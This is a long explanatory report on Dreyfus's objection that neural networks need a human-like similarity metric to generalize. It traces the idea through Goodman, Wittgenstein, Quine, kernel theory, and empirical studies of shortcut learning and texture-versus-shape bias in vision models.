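# Dreyfus's similarity objection to neural networks and the alignment problem of concepts that generalize wrongly

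## What did Dreyfus object to in neural networks?

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a well-known critic of artificial intelligence. His brother Stuart taught industrial engineering and operations research there. Starting in 1988, they made what this report calls the similarity objection in their writings. They argued that an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples, will not extend what it learns to new cases as people do unless it shares the human sense of which things are similar. The brothers offered this as a reason to doubt that networks would become intelligent. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, have a related worry that a capable system may learn a goal or value in training and extend it to new cases in a way its makers did not intend.

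Hubert Dreyfus and his brother raised the objection even though they rather liked neural networks. Since 1965 Hubert had attacked the older approach to AI, which tried to produce intelligence by giving a computer facts and rules. He held that common sense is mostly skill at dealing with things and people, and that nobody could write all of it down. Neural networks did not need those rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a book from 1972, Dreyfus (1992) compared himself and his brother to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who climbs out of a manhole holding a red flag just as the revolutionaries come round the corner. But he also thought that the problem of common sense would return in neural networks as a problem of generalization.

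### How a network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and passes it on to other units. The strength of a connection determines how much that number affects the receiving unit. Some units take in the input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Others give the output, such as a unit that is on for "tank" and off for "no tank". Between them are the hidden units. The network's knowledge of the task is stored in its connection strengths rather than in rules that someone wrote.

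Those strengths start out random, and training adjusts them. The designer collects examples that each pair an input with the right output. The network produces an output for an example, and a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the error to find how changing each strength would reduce it. Training then changes all the strengths slightly, and the process repeats. NETtalk, a 1980s network that turned printed text into speech, trained on several pages of text. For every string of seven characters, it received the correct pronunciation of the middle one. At first its speech sounded like noise, but after many hours of training a native speaker could easily understand it.

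A network computes a function f(x, w), where x is the input and w is the list of connection strengths. Training adjusts w to make f(x, w) equal the right output for every x among the examples. This constrains the network's output only for those inputs, so its output for any other input depends on which w training happens to reach.

The purpose of training a network is to have it handle inputs it did not see in training. NETtalk would have been worthless if it could read only the pages it had trained on. A network generalizes when it responds to new inputs on the basis of its training examples, and designers usually check this by holding back some examples and testing the network on them afterwards.

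### What counts as the same type

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus started from a premise every network builder accepted, that an intelligent network that has seen enough inputs paired with one output should give that output for further inputs of the same type. They then asked, "What counts as the same type?" The designer has a definition in mind and scores the network by it, but the network gets only examples that fit this definition, and those examples fit many other definitions as well.

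Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, but 14 also fits, since the gaps are then 2, 4 and 6. The Dreyfus brothers noted that all such questions on intelligence tests have more than one possible answer, but that most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. A network may not generalize in the way people find reasonable. When it gives a surprising output, its designer may conclude that it failed to generalize. An onlooker could equally say that it generalized correctly by a different definition, one that matched the designer's on every training example and first differed on this new input.

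The training examples don't determine the network's similarity metric, which measures how alike two inputs are for a given learner and so fixes how it extends its training to new cases. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) explained that this is because everything resembles everything else, and differs from it, in indefinitely many ways, an idea with a long history in philosophy.

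### The tank story

The brothers' illustration became far more famous than their argument. According to *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the US Army wanted to use an early neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks partly behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network also correctly sorted photographs held out of training, which impressed the army even more. To confirm the result, the researchers went back and took more photographs in the same wood, but the network failed totally on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

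The held-back pictures matter most for the argument because the network classified them correctly and so passed the designers' usual test of generalization. But they came from the same two days as the other pictures, so the test could not show whether the network had learned to recognize tanks or shadows.

The brothers' article calls the tank story a "legend", but Hubert's book from the same year tells it as fact. Jeff Kaufman noted the difference in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), where he looked for the story's source. Neither text cites one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the longest search for an origin, collects dozens of versions. They disagree about nearly everything, including whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the camera was on the ground or in the air, whether the setting was forest or desert, and whether the giveaway was clouds, the time of day or how the film was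 developed. In some, the weather is reversed. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. None of the versions leads back to a first-hand report.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, who worked on computer vision in the early 1960s, wrote in a 2013 email that a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. No record shows that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have concerned the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs for the army and published on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough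 for the army to classify the final reports. A preliminary study for the project describes a processing step that removes the absolute brightness of an image, which would have made such a mistake unlikely. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the failure probably never happened.

The argument about types does not need the story to be true, since it concerns only what could happen. The Dreyfuses also drew two conclusions from the story, and neither follows. In the article, they conclude that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization if it is to share our sense of appropriate generalization. In the book, they conclude that it must share our commonsense understanding of the world. Photographs of tanks in both kinds of weather would have removed the shadow cue without any change to the network, though some other accidental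 difference might have taken its place. It takes further argument to get from the claim that the examples leave the type open to the claim that the network must be like a brain.

### Networks that agree only on their examples

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that a network has too many adjustable strengths for even tens of thousands of correctly answered cases to determine them. In the notation above, a great many different lists w satisfy every training condition, and each gives a different function away from the examples. Which list a network ends up with depends on its random starting strengths, how the designer coded the inputs and outputs as numbers, and the exact rule for adjusting strengths, none of which has anything to do with the task. Two networks could therefore agree on every training case and differ "completely" on new ones. If this is usual, there is little reason to trust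 what any one network does with a new case.

This complaint is separate from the one about types. A designer might be content to let a network group things in its own way, but would still have a problem if a second network with the same training grouped them in yet another way. The brothers also suspected that published successes hid the problem, because researchers trained many networks with different architectures and settings and then publicized the one that happened to do best on some additional test cases.

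The evidence for the objection mostly concerned the insides of small networks. Analysts examined NETtalk's hidden units after several training runs from different random starts and found no consistent set of features that the network relied on. Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network on family relationships, and some of its hidden units corresponded roughly to things people notice, such as generation and nationality. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported in 1988 that the same network, trained from other random starts, seemed to learn the relationships without any obvious use of those features. These findings are consistent with the objection but don't establish it, because two networks can work differently inside and still give the same answers. The 1992 article has no figures on how often separately trained networks disagree about new cases, which researchers later measured.

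Two surgeons or two chess masters have met different cases in a different order, with different successes and failures, yet they tend to agree about what to do in a new situation. The Dreyfus brothers thought this agreement would be a mystery if learning were only associating inputs with outputs.

### Why people agree

Hubert Dreyfus looked to the body to explain why people generalize alike, following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who treated perception as something a living body does. He first made the argument in 1996, in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*. There he asked how trial and error could teach people to generalize alike if everything is similar to everything else in countless ways. He answered that something must narrow the possibilities beforehand. The 2002 paper gives the same answer with small changes and names three constraints.

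One is the architecture of the brain, which gives us some ways of seeing from the start, as if we had already learned them. Dreyfus's example is the perceptual constants that Gestalt psychologists studied, such as our tendency to see an object as staying the same size when it moves away.

The order and frequency of experience also affect how any network generalizes. People who train a network choose the order, but for a creature that learns on its own, the order depends on its body and surroundings. Humans encounter things within arm's reach early and often, so they all learn to recognize similarities in how things can be reached and grasped.

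The remaining constraint is satisfaction. A learner has to register some outcomes as success, and situations come to count as similar when the same response to them leads towards success. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a signal that scores its actions, the researcher decides what earns a good score, which nobody does for an animal. In the 1996 version, satisfaction has more to do with the equilibrium a creature feels when it is coping well than with pleasure and pain. A person feels this equilibrium, for example, on finding the right distance from which to look at a painting.

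Dreyfus had already made the point about success in the 1992 book, in a passage on reinforcement learning written with his brother's help. He was impressed by a program that had learned backgammon from hundreds of thousands of games against itself and played like a good tournament player. But the rules of backgammon determine what to reward, and everyday life has no such rule, so the programmer would have to invent one that scored every possible action in every possible situation. People manage without one because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether what they are doing is appropriate.

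From this Dreyfus concluded in 2002 that a network without a body is at a serious disadvantage. It has no up and down, no front and back, no preferred way of moving and no feelings about its failures, so the odds are "overwhelming" against its seeing the similarities we see. In 1996 he had gone further, saying that networks would not acquire our skills until someone put them into robots with bodies like ours. These statements vary in confidence from text to text. The 1988 essay says that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size and architecture, the 1992 article says that it must, and the 2002 paper says that the three constraints "may be" all one needs to explain human agreement.

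Even if shared brains, bodies and satisfactions explain why people generalize alike, a learner without them might still arrive at the same groupings another way, for instance from an enormous record of how people have grouped things. Dreyfus had an argument that this was unlikely but none that it was impossible, and his talk of odds suggests that he knew this.

### The designer's dilemma

To keep a network from generalizing wrongly, network builders of the time would decide in advance which generalizations were acceptable for a problem. They called this set the hypothesis space, and they would design the network so that it could produce no generalization outside it. For example, a designer might build a network whose answer cannot change when the whole picture moves a little to the left. After a few examples, several generalizations in the set would still fit. After enough examples, only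 one would fit, and the network would then give the output the designer considered right for every new input.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted in 1988 that restricting a network's possible generalizations works for toy problems, where nobody disputes what a reasonable generalization is. They objected that in real situations, much of intelligence consists of generalizing in the way the context calls for. A network confined to one set of acceptable answers displays the intelligence its designer built in for one context, but it lacks the common sense to adapt to another. If the designer leaves the set open, generalization is again arbitrary. According to the 1992 book, builders had at first been pleased that their networks were blank slates, but this arbitrariness drove them to restrict the possibilities.

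Dreyfus objected to restrictions on a network's generalizations that a designer draws up by hand for one problem, based on the designer's own understanding of it. Restriction itself cannot be the fault, because on Dreyfus's own account the architecture of the human brain also rules out most possible generalizations before any experience. Whether a designer could find restrictions loose enough to work in every context but tight enough to produce human generalizations was an open question, and Dreyfus and his brother thought nobody had any idea how to do it.

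### Chess, and rules before experience

Dreyfus and Dreyfus did see one possible solution, based on their account of how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about simple features, such as control of the centre and the value of the pieces. With practice, the player notices things that no rule defines, such as a weakness on the king's side. The expert looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. The expert no longer uses the rules, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed in 1992 that learning them has a lasting effect on the brain. Students who have learned the same rules start gaining real experience with similar brains. Later experience changes each brain differently, but rarely so much that two experts respond to a position in totally different ways. A network that learned rules before learning from experience, instead of starting from random connection strengths, might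 avoid arbitrary generalization in the same way.

The Dreyfus brothers admitted that no one knew how neurons support the sort of thinking a beginner does consciously. A designer also couldn't simply write in the concepts. In chess, "weakness on the king side" probably has no definition, and a learner picks it up by seeing many instances in different positions. A designer would first have to model how such concepts arise, and only then give the system massive experience to learn from.

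Their main concession, in the same article, was that they saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks should fail in isolated domains such as chess, where bodily needs and social life hardly matter. Hubert added in 1996 that even a being without a body could master the game by playing on an imagined board. He thought a large enough network should be able to tell apart the roughly 50,000 kinds of position that a grandmaster distinguishes, without a measure of similarity from its designer. Two positions would count as similar if training led the network to respond to them in similar ways. On this reasoning, a similarity metric that comes from training is good enough for chess, and the objection applies most strongly where human needs and customs decide which differences matter.

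The Dreyfuses expected a network that generalized differently from us to be incompetent. In the 1992 book, Dreyfus allowed that detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks, but he rejected the hope that networks unlike our brains might make exciting new generalizations and add to our intelligence. If a system treated mirror images as different and grouped together everything that had some red on it, he thought, we would not learn from it but would call it unteachable, or just stupid. Ten years later he wrote that disembodied creatures would look to us "hopelessly stupid" in a world arranged for bodies like ours. The network in the tank legend was useless to the army, and its makers found that out with the next roll of film. The argument does not consider the danger of a machine that groups things by an alien measure and is still very good at getting things done, because the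 Dreyfuses thought the alien measure would stop it from being good at much.

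## Why do the training examples not settle which cases are alike?

Dreyfus's premise that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways is at least as old as Plato. In the *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras concedes that even white resembles black in some way. He adds that one could prove all things alike by such means, but that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small resemblance. *Similarity* (2010), a post about biological classification on the blog Evolving Thoughts, puts this passage next to the opening of "Seven Strictures on Similarity", a 1970 essay in which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

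Goodman argued that calling two things alike means little until someone says in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may compare bags by shape, colour and make, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why.

Counting shared properties does not show which cases are alike, because if every group of things counts as a property, any two things share the same number of them. Among a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, any two belong together to four groups, since each of the other two objects can be in or out. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups. By this count, the red square is no more like the red circle than it is like the blue circle. It comes out more like the red circle only if some groups, such as the red things, get more weight than others, such as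 the red square together with the blue circle. Goodman thought no fixed list of important properties could solve this, because importance changes with the purpose.

The psychologist Amos Tversky later proposed an exact formula for similarity, which adds up the weighted features that two things share and subtracts the weighted features that only one of them has. *Similarity* calls this the best general definition available, but notes that its results depend entirely on which features and weights are chosen. Goodman was therefore too harsh in calling similarity a quack, but he was right that something other than similarity has to determine the weights.

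### Green and grue

Goodman's best-known puzzle applies the same idea to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) introduces it by comparing two inferences. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men there are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the properties involved.

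Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what the difference is. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that an emerald first examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which would make it blue. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help, just as more photographs from the same two days would not have helped in the tank legend.

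"Grue" can't be dismissed as a trick just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so neither logic nor grammar favours ours.

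Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose between the predictions, and Goodman did not think anyone could ask for a deeper justification. But a network that starts from random connection strengths has made no past predictions that would favour one grouping over another.

### Going on in the same way

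Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives the classic reason to doubt that a designer could close the gap by giving the learner a rule as well as examples. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier shows otherwise, and he can extend any further instruction in a way nobody expected too. In 1982 Saul Kripke turned this into a more general puzzle about whether any fact about a person's past determines which rule that person was following, and philosophers have since compared it with grue.

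Wittgenstein thought that training and shared custom make one continuation the right one. He thought no further rule could do this, but he did not conclude that rules are useless. His view is close to Dreyfus's account of human agreement, though Dreyfus put more weight on the body.

### Quine's answer from evolution

W. V. Quine argued in his essay "Natural Kinds" that experience alone does not supply a standard of similarity. He thought some standard must be innate, because learning could not start without one. In an example quoted in *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond the same way more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without "some such prior spacing of qualities", Quine wrote, every stimulus would be equally like and unlike every other, and no habit could form.

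Quine then asked why the innate standard should suit the world, and he credited natural selection. Creatures whose predictions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. In the passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that a person's standards change with age. Science eventually replaces them with standards by which things are alike if they could take each other's place in the workings of nature.

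This explains why human standards work well enough and, since people share ancestors, why they are much the same across people. It doesn't show that they are the only good ones. Selection could eliminate a standard only for mistakes that harmed our ancestors, and Quine's own remarks about science imply that better standards exist. Training a network similarly eliminates ways of grouping things that give wrong answers on the training examples. Any grouping that gives the right answers there survives, including the equivalents of grue.

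*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, lists the problem of natural kinds among those that AI must evade rather than solve. Someone who writes a program's facts by hand can evade the problem, because the words in the facts already divide things into kinds. Evading it is harder with a learning system, which can't respond to a new case without treating it as more like some old cases than others. Relatedly, the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning show that no learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen cases.

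### Scoring a new case by its likeness to old ones

In one family of learning programs, the similarity metric is an explicit formula. These programs are kernel machines, and a kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives a number for how alike two inputs are. To score a new input x, a kernel machine compares it with each training example x₁, …, xₙ and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

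Training sets the weights a₁, …, aₙ and the constant b, but the designer usually picks K beforehand (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022, *Can neural networks extrapolate?*). A common choice is a K that shrinks as the distance between two inputs grows, so that the nearest training examples have the most influence.

Suppose a designer labels red squares +1 and blue circles −1. One learner measures the likeness of two figures by adding 0.7 if they have the same shape and 0.3 if they have the same colour. Let the red square have weight +1, the blue circle −1, and b be zero. A red circle shares its colour with the red square, which contributes 0.3, and its shape with the blue circle, which contributes −0.7. Its score is −0.4, so the learner puts it with the blue circles. A second learner counts colour as 0.7 and shape as 0.3, so it gives the red circle +0.4 and puts it with the red squares.

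| Case | Learner that favours shape | Learner that favours colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red square (training, +1) | +1 | +1 |
| Blue circle (training, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Red circle (new) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Blue square (new) | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Both learners fit the training data perfectly but disagree about every other case. Adding more red squares and blue circles would not change this. Adding a red circle labelled +1 would make them agree, because any score these learners can give is the sum of a part for shape and a part for colour. If red squares and red circles both score +1, shape makes no difference, so both learners must give the blue square −1. This works because the learners can compare things in only two respects. If they could also compare sizes, and every red object in training were larger than every blue one, they could disagree again about a small red square.

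### When is a trained network a kernel machine?

The designer of a neural network does not write down a K, but one appears in the mathematics of training. For a network f(x, w), imagine changing each connection strength in w by a tiny amount and noting how much the output for x would change. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x). A training step that corrects the output for one example also moves the outputs for other inputs, and how far it moves them depends on

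K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. This is the tangent kernel. By this measure, two inputs are alike for a network if the same small changes in its connection strengths would move its output for both.

If the training steps are infinitely small and the designer scores errors by their squares, the output for any input x changes at a rate proportional to

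(y₁ − f(x₁))K(x, x₁) + … + (yₙ − f(xₙ))K(x, xₙ)

where yᵢ is the right answer for xᵢ. This has the form of a kernel machine whose weights are the network's current errors. Courtois and colleagues stress that the match is exact for the rate of change. It is harder to say what the finished network is, because the gradients depend on w, and so the kernel itself changes during training.

In the special case where a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). That function depends only on the number of layers, the rule each unit uses to turn its input into an activation, and the spread of the random starting strengths. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network, fully trained,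 gives the same predictions as a kernel machine with this kernel.

In this limit, the designer's choices fix the similarity metric before the network has seen any data, much as the Dreyfuses feared. But it also removes their worry that separately trained networks might generalize to new cases in completely different ways. Infinitely wide networks of the same design share one kernel, so they can differ only through what remains of their random initial outputs after training, though the way they generalize may not match ours.

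Real networks have finite width, and researchers dispute how well the description fits them. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, kept the kernel form by adding up the tangent kernel along the path that the connection strengths take in training. His theorem assumes very small training steps but no particular width. He acknowledged that the weights in his formula depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has the same weights for every input. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) obtains constant weights, provided that the error on each training example never changes sign during training. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact kernel form for finite networks that sort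 inputs into classes, with training steps of ordinary size.

All these results for finite networks use kernels that depend on the path of training. Nobody can write down such a kernel before training the network, so the results don't show that the designer chose the metric. They do support the idea that a trained network has its own similarity metric, which need not match how close the raw inputs are. In Domingos's example of a sine wave, the peaks can be far apart and still count as similar because the model's gradients there are alike. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the kernels of finite networks have "non-intuitive properties", which may explain why networks fail on inputs unlike their training data.

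### Features that come from the data

The main reply to the Dreyfuses is that deep (many-layered) networks learn their own features. A feature is something about the input that hidden units respond to, such as an edge in a picture. If training changes the features, it also changes which inputs are alike for the network, so the similarity metric comes partly from the data. A metric learned from a lot of data would give the designer a way to avoid the dilemma.

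Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) studies how designers scale the starting strengths of a network's connections and the size of its training steps as the network gets wider. It proves that, in the infinite-width limit, every scheme within a broad family leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, never both. Yang and Hu also trained networks on text to represent each word by a list of numbers. The positions of American city and state names were essentially random with the fixed kernel, but with feature learning the cities separated from the states as the networks grew wider. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that in another test from the same work, on word analogies, the fixed kernel's accuracy was close to zero.

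It is less clear how much of deep learning's success comes from learned features. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that a fixed-kernel network can match a feature-learning one by selecting useful features from its infinite supply of frozen ones. He found that fixed-kernel models did worse than finite networks even when he prevented the finite ones from learning features, and that a different training method closed the gap. If he is right, the poor record of fixed kernels is weak evidence that learned features are important.

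A very small network is enough to show what the reply achieves. Write shape as +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue. Each of these numbers passes through two connections in a row on its way to the output. Both connections for shape have strength p, and both for colour have strength q, so the output is

f = p² × shape + q² × colour

This network's tangent kernel weights shape and colour in the ratio p² to q². Training changes p and q, so it can change the metric.

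If p starts at 0.2 and q at 0.1, shape counts four times as much as colour. Training on red squares and blue circles, as before, raises p and q by the same percentage at every step, because shape and colour predict the label equally well. Training ends when the output for a red square reaches 1, with p² = 0.8 and q² = 0.2. A red circle then scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. With the starting strengths swapped, it scores +0.6. In both cases the network has learned the task, but the feature that started stronger still counts four times as much as the other.

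If the training set also includes red circles labelled +1 and blue squares labelled −1, shape no longer predicts the label, and training drives p towards 0 and q towards 1 from either starting point. This time the metric does come from the data. It also carries over to later tasks. If the same network were then trained on new examples in which shape and colour again went together, its predictions would depend almost entirely on colour from the start.

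Domingos would call this selection, because he doubts that deep networks discover new representations and thinks that gradient descent only picks from features the network's form already contains. That fits the small network, which had shape and colour from the beginning. But selecting features is enough to change which things count as alike, so the reply to the Dreyfuses doesn't depend on whether deep networks discover new representations.

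The reply does show that a network's similarity metric need not be either the designer's or arbitrary. A large and varied set of examples separates many cues that go together in a small one, and when people supply the labels, the network picks up some of the human sense of similarity. But it does so only where grouping things differently would have produced a wrong answer in training. If two cues always went together, the examples favour neither, and the architecture, starting connection strengths and training procedure determine which one the network uses. There is no mathematical reason to expect it to use the one people would, and researchers can find out only by testing it on inputs that separate the cues, such as a picture with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

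## Do trained networks rely on cues that people would not use?

When researchers test networks on inputs that separate the cues, they often find that a network relies on a cue its designers did not have in mind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general, like the shadows in the tank story. A network that relies on a shortcut can pass the usual test on held-back examples but fails on inputs unlike its training data (out of distribution).

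In their simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so shape, size or position would each have been enough to separate the two. Most people would say the task was about shape, but the network used position. It did well on held-back pictures with the same layout but could only guess once the researchers moved the stars and moons elsewhere.

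The same thing happens in real applications. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so identifying the hospital was enough to make fairly good predictions. A language model seemed to have learned to reason, but its score fell to chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the dataset. Such a correlation might be a word that occurs more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

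More data does not necessarily help. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so additional photographs will mostly show grass too. Networks that do well on such pictures have failed to recognize a cow on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Students who learn a chapter by rote can also do better on a multiple-choice exam than students who understand it. The student case counts against the Dreyfuses' claim that a learner needs a brain like ours to avoid the tank network's mistake, since the students had such brains and still did not learn what their teacher intended. The rats fit Hubert Dreyfus's view better,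 because a rat's body makes smells important to it, while the human experimenters overlooked the smell of the paint.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks and people rely on the same cues to recognize objects. They collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The texture for an animal was its skin or fur, while the texture for a man-made object was often many of those objects side by side, such as bottles. A style-transfer program then redrew the objects with these textures, producing 1,280 pictures. In most of them, the shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

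Ten people classified these pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. The participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, classified the same pictures. They had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers had used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately.

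Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still showed a substantial preference for shape when told to ignore it and report the texture.

To find out whether the networks' preference came from their design or their training, the researchers repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved shapes but broke the link between texture and label, much as the red circles and blue squares broke the link between shape and label in the small network above. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures. The architecture could use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to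 favor it.

A further test confirmed that small details are often enough to label an ordinary photograph. A network that could only look at patches 9 pixels wide still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary pictures, out of 1,000 possible labels. It scored only 10% when trained and tested on stylized pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures scored 92.9% on ordinary pictures but 16.4% on stylized ones, whereas the one trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures also coped better with most kinds of distortion, although its training had included none of them.

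These results support the Dreyfuses' claim that networks can extend their examples differently from people, but not their expectation that such networks would be incompetent. The networks that relied on the elephant's skin rather than the cat's outline were very accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Larger models choose shape more often

Later models come much closer to people on this test. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network chose the shape 87% of the time, a closer match to human preferences than any earlier model. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) then reported 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. These programs generate pictures from text, but the researchers used them to classify pictures. It seemed possible that learning to produce pictures leads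 a system to use the cues people use.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. When Imagen is used as a classifier, it first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. A version of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, normally chose the shape 60% of the time. This rose to 91% when the researchers shrank the test pictures and enlarged them again, and to 96%, the same as people, when they blurred the pictures instead. The network's connection strengths had not changed. A network can therefore score high on the test because the texture is hard to make out, without having learned to give texture less weight.

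Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), the wording of the question can to some extent shift whether these models rely more on shape or texture. But they tend to make errors similar to one another's and to those of the component that processes the picture, so language does not replace the cues that component supplies.

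### Do people and networks get the same pictures wrong?

Two observers can choose shape equally often and still find different pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compared errors picture by picture. They counted two observers as agreeing on a picture if both were right or both were wrong. Accurate observers agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If the observers are right on fractions p and q of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

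e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If they actually agree on a fraction c, their error consistency is

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

If two observers are each right on 95% of pictures, we should expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 90.5% of pictures by chance. κ is 0 if they agree only that often, about 0.47 if they agree on 95%, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures.

On the cue-conflict pictures, agreement (κ) was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, agreed with people about as little (0.066) but agreed much more with ResNet-50 (0.711). The two networks had different designs and still agreed with each other more than people did, so they shared a way of generalizing that differed from people's. The Dreyfuses had feared instead that networks with the same training might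 differ completely on new cases. The CORnet-S result is also some evidence against the idea that building a network more like a brain is enough to make it generalize like a person.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models were by then more accurate than people on most of these sets, but their errors still differed from human ones. More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. The amount of training data made the most difference, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, came especially close to people.

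Networks may agree with one another because they rely on the same shortcuts. If so, two very different networks trained on the same data should agree more than two identical networks trained on very different data, and the 2021 study found evidence of this.

More preference for shape does not always make errors more human. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered pictures made a ResNet choose shape more often but made its errors less like people's. The figures that Wolff and colleagues give for newer models show the same lack of a simple relationship:

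| Observer | Shape choices | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

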